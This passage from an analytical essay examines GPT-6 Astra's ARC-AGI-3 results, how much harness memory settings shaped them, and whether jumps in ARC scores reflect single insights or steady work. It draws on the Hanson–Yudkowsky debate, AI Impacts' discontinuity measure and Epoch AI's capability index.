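| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

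With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

That row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation. If Astra does no private reasoning at this setting, there is none to discard, but the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The summary of earlier play may therefore matter more than the retained reasoning, at least for this model. A run with only one of the two features would help show how much each contributes, but ARC Prize didn't publish one.

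In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. A model with a little private reasoning may do its thinking there and then lose it. ARC Prize doesn't explain the pattern. It uses a single run for each score, so some of this difference may be noise, as may some of the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% with the adapter.

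Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW did too, but later noted that the two scores came from different harnesses and that the proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The closest comparison for Astra's adapter result is Sol's 38.3%, which OpenAI measured with the same two features but on the public games. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, so the memory settings explain only part of the rise since July.

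Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers complained that the 99.9% score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. TNW says the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and ARC Prize's definition would let another company's model run with that company's own equivalents. The more reasonable complaint is that scores from different adapters may not be comparable, because each company designs its own. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

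All of Astra's runs cost much more than testing people did. With the adapter at high effort, a game cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize suggests that a better comparison would be the electricity a person's brain uses, which costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. The runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy. In the adapter runs, more reasoning made the whole test cheaper, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns.

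### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The RHAE score hides most of this advantage because it is capped. Without the cap, an AI that took half as many actions as the baseline would earn four times the baseline score.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize thought that AIs might finish the games but would need many more actions than people to explore them. It still finds this with brute-force methods, but frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it about as efficiently as people.

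In Chollet's terms, actions are experience. His 2019 definition would count Astra as more intelligent than people if it reached the same skill with less experience and no more relevant prior knowledge. Nobody has measured that knowledge. Astra might have learned from millions of other games in training how to tell a wall from a goal, as people learn it from childhood and from playing games.

The human baseline may also overstate how many actions people need. ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, not for saving moves, and trying a key is easier than working out beforehand what it will do. A model's thinking uses computing time, which RHAE does not count. If ARC Prize had charged testers for every action, they would probably have used fewer, although this is unlikely to account for a difference of half.

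### Notes in an invented shorthand

In the Standard harness, a model's notes are part of its visible output, so outsiders can read them. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, a public game where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, Astra wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number at the end of each verb is a colour. Another note from the same game lists the cells the player must click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and that it was facing west.

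ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. ARC Prize calls them an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language, and a computer couldn't run them. But they separate the state of the game from the rules and the plan, much as a program would, and Astra could carry all three to the next turn in a few words.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, another team's harness that includes a place to run code. For each game, Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, code that reproduced the game's rules, search algorithms and planners. In the public game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote a second that included fighting the guards, a third that predicted where the patrols would move, and a fourth that compared predictions with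 what happened on the screen.

A player with an accurate copy of the game can try out thousands of moves there without adding to its action count, then make only the best ones in the real game. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of a model and its software.

Others have built this into their harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, includes a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games for $2,986 in July. Its model can have a separate builder write a runnable copy of the game, which the system tests against observations. Another entry, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule would have produced everything it has seen before it can take another action. TNW reports that with NVIDIA's harness, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to finishing every level. These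 results are weak evidence about unfamiliar games, because the makers could study the public ones, but they show that other models besides Astra could play well with suitable support.

### The competition for small models

ARC Prize also runs a competition on ARC-AGI-3 for open systems. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, at 6.71%, built a map of the states it had seen. Both systems explored as much as they could to try to come across a winning sequence. ARC Prize designed the final benchmark to penalize this approach by counting actions and rejecting games that random play could solve too often.

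For the 2026 contest, ARC Prize awarded a first interim prize to the best open entries as of the end of June. The top entry, The Duck by Tufa Labs, uses an open language model with 27 billion parameters. The model receives the board as Python variables, a picture and text. It writes and runs code to study the board, takes an action, looks at the result and continues. The second- and third-place entries instead show pictures of the board to a model of similar size, which outputs its next moves directly.

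Tufa Labs reported that its hand-written tools made the model worse, and that the model did better when it could improvise its own. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to giving the model images. The third-place entry could propose several moves and choose between them, but its best run had all of this turned off. Like ARC Prize's harness, The Duck drops the oldest messages when its history gets too long, so a small model can use this method and still beat similar ones. The second interim round closed on 30 September.

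### Is this the program synthesis that was missing?

Chollet complained in 2024 that language models fetch stored programs instead of building new ones. On tu93, Astra appears to have built a new one. It must have seen standard maze-solving programs many times in training, but the rules for the guards and patrols are specific to that game, so Astra had to infer them from play and add them to its program. It also checked the result against its observations, which Chollet had thought o3 could not reliably do.

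It is harder to tell whether Astra did program synthesis in the Standard harness, because it had no tool for running code. Under the broad definition that Chollet and colleagues now use, shorthand rules that explain what has happened and predict what will happen next still count as a program. A narrow definition requires explicit code and a search through alternatives, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra meets it because its private reasoning is hidden.

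The games s5i5, wa30 and tu93 are public, so ARC Prize's examples of notes and code come from games that OpenAI could have used in training. The scores are better evidence because they come from hidden games that ARC Prize designed to differ from the public ones. A company could still train its models on many similar games, but that training would have to teach a model how to explore an unfamiliar game, which is much closer to the ability in question than learning the colours of ARC grids.

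ARC Prize's own assessment is mostly favourable. Its article, which Chollet reviewed before publication, says that the benchmark required AI to efficiently build models of how a game works and to reach goals without instructions, and that "Astra clears this bar." It calls Astra a step-function change. According to Live Science, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, praised how efficiently Astra learns and its ability to solve new environments. ARC Prize's article doesn't use the term "program synthesis" or say whether Astra changes the foundation's view that reasoning models depend on their knowledge of a domain.

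ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree more about what to call the result. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date the creation of general AI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is general AI, and TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was general AI. The games have fixed rules, a definite end and predictable results for every action, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and innovate in open-ended ways.

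## Whether the score jumps look like single insights or steady work

ARC Prize described o3's December 2024 score as a step-function increase in AI capabilities, and it used almost the same words for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. We would expect sudden jumps if progress on ARC depended on a few large insights, but scores can also jump while researchers improve their systems steadily.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

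In 2008, Robin Hanson, the economist who expects mostly small advances, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everybody else. That is more likely if progress comes in large lumps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

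Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway.

Yudkowsky thought that some insights are far more valuable than others because they make a whole range of problems easier to solve. He also pointed out that steady work can have sudden results. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer, and Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining at the 57th layer, although that layer was much like the 56th. Yudkowsky expected something similar from an AI that improves its own thinking. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he wrote that this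 self-improvement should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his term for explosive growth.

Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, with many small and a few large. In *The Age of Em*, as quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research. Chollet claimed nearly the opposite, that o3 proved "architecture is everything".

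The dispute resumed in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson answered that one big gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how lumpy progress is, just as one big earthquake hardly changes the estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He added that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. If o3 and Astra were both big jumps, the ARC results would be evidence of that kind.

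### Measuring the o3 jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures such jumps by how many years ahead of the earlier trend they arrived. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It also checks whether a jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

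In Chollet's summary of ARC-AGI-1, o3 looks like a big jump. Language models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, or 1.25 points a year. Seven months later, the smaller o3 run scored 75.7%, a gain that would have taken about 57 years at the old rate.

But this summary leaves out the models between GPT-4o and o3. With these included, and with the average rate since GPT-3 recalculated at each step, as AI Impacts does, the result is very different:

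| Model | Date | Score | Earlier rate, points per year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% | 1.25 | 7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | 3.4 | 1 |
| o1, high setting | December 2024 | 35% | 4.2 | 4 |
| o3 preview, smaller run | December 2024 | 75.7% | 7.6 | 5 |

None of these steps reaches ten years. But o1-preview, o1 and o3 arguably all came from the same idea, so the table may split one jump into three. If the three models count as a single advance over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that advance arrived about 18 years early. If the comparison includes every kind of solver, o3 was only about three years ahead of the trend, since the best contest entries had already gone from 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on the comparison, and no choice makes it large by AI Impacts' standard. Even the 56-year figure is probably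 not robust, since it extrapolates from two points, one of which is zero.

A jump can be important without registering on this measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend. The best chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. By contrast, the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in message speed, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per weight of explosive.

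AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from such jumps, even though AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. This supports Hanson's view that most progress comes from smaller advances, although about a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump.

ARC-AGI-3 is too new for the method to be very informative. Judged by release date, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost two years ahead of the trend set by earlier models, Claude Opus 5 just over one year, and Astra less than half a year. The later jumps look smaller partly because each earlier jump had raised the average rate.

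### The same scores on a log-odds scale

Percentages are a poor scale for measuring ability, since a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Researchers who compare models on many tests often use a model from educational testing instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

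```
P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))
```

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Rearranging this gives

```
ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a(θ − b)
```

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. If ability rises steadily, so do the log-odds, but the percentage of correct answers stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply through the middle and then flattens. On the log-odds scale, going from 5% to 50% is as much progress as going from 50% to 95%.

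In log-odds, GPT-4o's 5% is −2.9 and o3's 75.7% is 1.1. GPT-3's score of zero has no finite log-odds, so we have to guess how often it would have succeeded with enough tasks. If it could solve one task in 400, its log-odds were −6.0, and o3 arrived about five years early, compared with 56 years using raw scores. If it could solve one in 100, o3 was about nine years early, and at one in 50, about 17. Most of the apparent jump disappears, but the exact amount depends on differences between very low success rates, which nobody measured.

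The log-odds scale also assumes that the scores all measure one ability that grows gradually, which Chollet denies. On that scale, if GPT-3 could solve one task in 400, it is about as far from GPT-4o as GPT-4o is from a model that scores 53%. Chollet thought that GPT-4o solved a few tasks by retrieving familiar patterns and that no amount of this would add up to solving new ones. On his view, the steady progress before o3 was progress in a different ability, and putting both abilities on one scale hides the change. The choice of scale therefore can't settle whether an ingredient was missing, though it does show that the steepness of the curve is weak evidence for one.

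### Why a score can jump when ability does not

Scores on new benchmarks usually start near zero because designers leave out tasks that current systems can do. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate puzzles and the best model solves 600. The designer keeps the 400 it failed, so that model scores zero. A second model that also solves 60% of puzzles, but makes independent mistakes, would solve about 240 of the 400. Real models tend to fail on the same puzzles, so the effect is smaller, but some of the first gains on any such test will come from this selection.

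ARC's designers mainly screened out tasks vulnerable to brute force. They removed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that program search could solve, and *ARC-AGI-3* says that a player pressing keys at random should not finish a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although tutorials can be easier. ARC Prize also let AI systems try early versions of some games in 2025 and used the results to guide the final design. This selection is reasonable, but it makes a low starting score weak evidence of how far models are from succeeding.

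*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* shows how easily people can misread ARC scores. In early 2026, it found that systems of every kind scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that current AI has a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had made its tasks harder by making the rules harder to combine, so lower scores were to be expected. By July, a commercial model had passed 90% on both benchmarks.

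The scoring rule can also make progress look sudden. ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Without squaring, they would get 50% and 10%. Each time a model halves its number of actions, its score quadruples, until it reaches the human baseline. In practice, *ARC-AGI-3* stops a model after five times as many actions as the human baseline, so the slowest attempts score zero.

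The squaring probably matters less than it seems, because ARC Prize found that frontier models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people. The level weights matter more. Later levels count for more, so a model that plays a six-level game at the human baseline's speed gets 4.8% for finishing one level, 14.3% for two, 28.6% for three, 47.6% for four and 71.4% for five. If models did equally well on every game, Sol's 7.8% would mean that it finished between one and two levels, Opus 5's 30.2% just over three, and Astra's 62.7% between four and five. This is still rapid progress for two months, but Astra's gain over Opus 5 would be about as many levels as Opus 5's gain over Sol.

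Companies also release models at intervals, so a chart of scores rises in steps even if their research advances smoothly. AI Impacts corrects for some of this by subtracting the years since the last record. Epoch AI checked its results by drawing straight lines between releases, since more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

How sudden the rise from o1 to o3 looks depends on which dates and versions are compared. Epoch AI dates the full o1 to 17 December 2024, and three days later OpenAI announced o3's scores, which raised the record from 35% to 75.7%. But OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, and that version scored 53% at its medium setting. Among models that customers could use, the rise was therefore 18 points in four months.

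### Precursors and rivals

A single insight should have few precursors, and rivals should need some time to copy it. Reasoning models had precursors, since researchers outside OpenAI were already prompting GPT-3 to write out its steps in 2022. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then developed the idea internally in projects called Q* and Strawberry, and sold the result as o1. Astra's result also had precursors, because OpenAI was already using the same memory settings in ChatGPT, and Duke University's harness had given a model similar memory months earlier.

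One can describe this history as a single idea, that models should reason at length before answering, or as years of effort to make it work. Yudkowsky would stress that the idea made many problems easier at once, while Hanson would stress how much effort it took.

The effect of removing the idea supports Yudkowsky's view. Base language models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so more data and computing power did not replace reasoning. DeepSeek also provides a nearly clean comparison, because it made its reasoning model R1 by training its base model V3 further. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. Base models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the extra training added about as much as a year of progress. Yet R1 scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, so o3's score required much more than this one idea.

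*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* has evidence for both sides. Every system in the survey that scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-1 adapted to each task, and this adaptation was worth about 20 to 30 points. That looks like one important idea, though the survey defines adaptation broadly enough to include changing a prompt. But scores also varied widely among solvers of the same general type. Those that write programs had a standard deviation of 27 points, while the average gap between types was about 15. How well researchers built a system seems to have mattered more than which approach they chose, which is what Hanson would expect. The comparison is rough, because many of the scores come from small samples of tasks.

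Rivals took surprisingly long to match o3 on ARC-AGI-1. xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% in July 2025, more than six months after the o3 preview, and Berman's solver then used Grok 4 to reach 79.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, three companies made gains within a month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its release on 18 November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% six days later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on 11 December. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 overtook Sol after 15 days.

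Models released so close together must have been in development at the same time, so one company can't have copied another's result. All three companies may have used the same public ideas, and they may have trained their models for the same kind of puzzle. Either way, no company had an insight that kept it ahead for long.

Recent leads have also been short outside ARC. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky cared about lumps mainly because a large one might let a single project leave all the others behind. Reasoning models may have been a lump, but competitors could copy them within months.

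### The fall in cost per task

Scores on their own hide how much a developer spent to get them. The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 tasks fell quickly, as the figures in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* show:

| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's GPT-4o solver | June 2024 | 50% (public tasks) | About $400 |
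| Berman's first solver | Late 2024 | 53.6% | $29 |
| o3 preview, smaller run | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, larger run | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Berman's second solver | 2025 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang's solver | 2025 | 77.1% | $2.56 or $3.97 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |

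The two sources give different costs for Pang's solver, which saves its programs in a library and reuses them on later tasks. This reuse cut calls to the language model from 36 per task to 10.

Berman's first solver, a search built on an ordinary language model, appeared in the same month as the smaller o3 run and cost almost the same. The o3 run scored 22 points higher, a large gap but much smaller than the 70 points between o3 and GPT-4o. The cost of o3 is an estimate, and OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

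*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* calculates that the cost of frontier performance fell by a factor of 390 in a year, from the larger o3 run to GPT-5.2 Pro, and attributes this mainly to fewer parallel samples, not better reasoning. The o3 results partly support this, because o3 cost 175 times less with 6 samples than with 1,024. But the 6-sample run also scored 12 points lower than the larger one, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than the 6-sample run for less than half the cost. Fewer samples therefore can't account for the whole improvement.

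Gemini 3 Flash scored 9 points more than the smaller o3 run and cost about 1/150 as much. The survey estimates that people would cost $0.30 to $0.60 per task at median wages, which is more than the model cost. Its own figure for Gemini 3 Flash therefore contradicts its claim that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance.

This pattern suggests that a large idea came first and a lot of steady work followed. Within about a year of o3's test, developers had made its score achievable on ordinary budgets by reusing programs, writing instructions in English or training better small models. Familiarity with the puzzles may also have lowered the cost, because a model trained on similar tasks needs less reasoning to solve them.

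### Whether broader measures jumped too

If o3 and Astra reflected large advances in general ability, other tests should have jumped at about the same time. Epoch AI's index is a good check because it covers many benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The two largest jumps in the index record since GPT-4 came with the first reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The smaller o1-mini scored slightly higher and raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6, and the full o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. From then until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no model raised the record by more than 3.2 points. The best reasoning models' scores have risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year.

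By AI Impacts' method, the September step put the index about two years ahead of the trend since GPT-4, compared with 56 years for o3 on ARC when the method is applied in its crudest form. The step also came before o3, which raised the index by only 2.4 points when OpenAI released it in April 2025. Reasoning models thus produced a later and larger jump on ARC Prize's tests than on the broad index.

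Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability, including its own index and a collection of mathematics tests. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for base models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A one-off jump followed by steady progress doesn't fully match either Hanson's view or Yudkowsky's.

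Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the acceleration. Within a few months, companies began to spend more computing power on each answer, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so it may have begun before the release of the models usually credited with it.

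The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems and five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. This may be because companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions, but Epoch AI has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. ARC puzzles are also easy to check, which makes them more like the tests on which progress accelerated.

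The jump on ARC-AGI-3 does not appear in the broad measures. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as Sol there, but Epoch AI gave them 161.6 and 161.1, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports scores of 61 for Opus 5 and 59 for Sol on a separate index of economically useful tasks, and notes that Opus 5's widest margin came on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments.

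This could mean that ARC-AGI-3 measures something other tests miss, as ARC Prize intended. It could also mean that the two models have similar abilities but Opus 5 was less affected by losing its private reasoning between moves. OpenAI's experiment makes the second explanation plausible, since different memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games without any change to the model.

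### Moving the goalposts

An obvious complaint about the ARC benchmarks is that ARC Prize releases a harder test whenever AI does well, then says general AI has not arrived. ARC Prize is open about this. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the benchmark.

When Chollet published o3's scores, he wrote that passing ARC had never been meant as proof of general AI, and that people will know general AI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. On this view, the goal has stayed the same, and each benchmark is a new attempt to find such tasks. He predicted that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of compute, and the released version scored 3% at its medium setting. He had begun work on the new tasks years before OpenAI announced o3, so they were not a reaction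 to its success.

This is a good reply to the charge that Chollet changed his standard after the fact. It also allows one to measure progress by how hard it has become to find suitable tasks:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's score | About 60% | About 60% | About 48% |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds per task | 3 to 5 minutes per task | 8 minutes per finished game |
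| First single AI system above the average person on hidden tasks | December 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Time since release | 5 years | 11 months | 5 months |

The human figures come from different groups tested under different conditions, so small differences mean little. But the tasks take people longer with each version, and AI systems catch up sooner. By Chollet's criterion, this is progress towards general AI, even though scores on every new benchmark began near zero.

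The criterion's phrase "easy for regular people" is vague, since only 42% of attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games succeeded. Nobody can show that creating such tasks is impossible, only that recent attempts have failed. The criterion also covers physical tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, Chollet's example from 2019, which a machine could fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

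ARC Prize's idea of testing self-improvement and open-ended innovation next may be harder to reconcile with his reply. Most people can't do AI research or make original discoveries on demand. Such a test could be useful, but if regular people would fail it too, a low AI score would not be evidence against general AI by the standard Chollet set in 2024.
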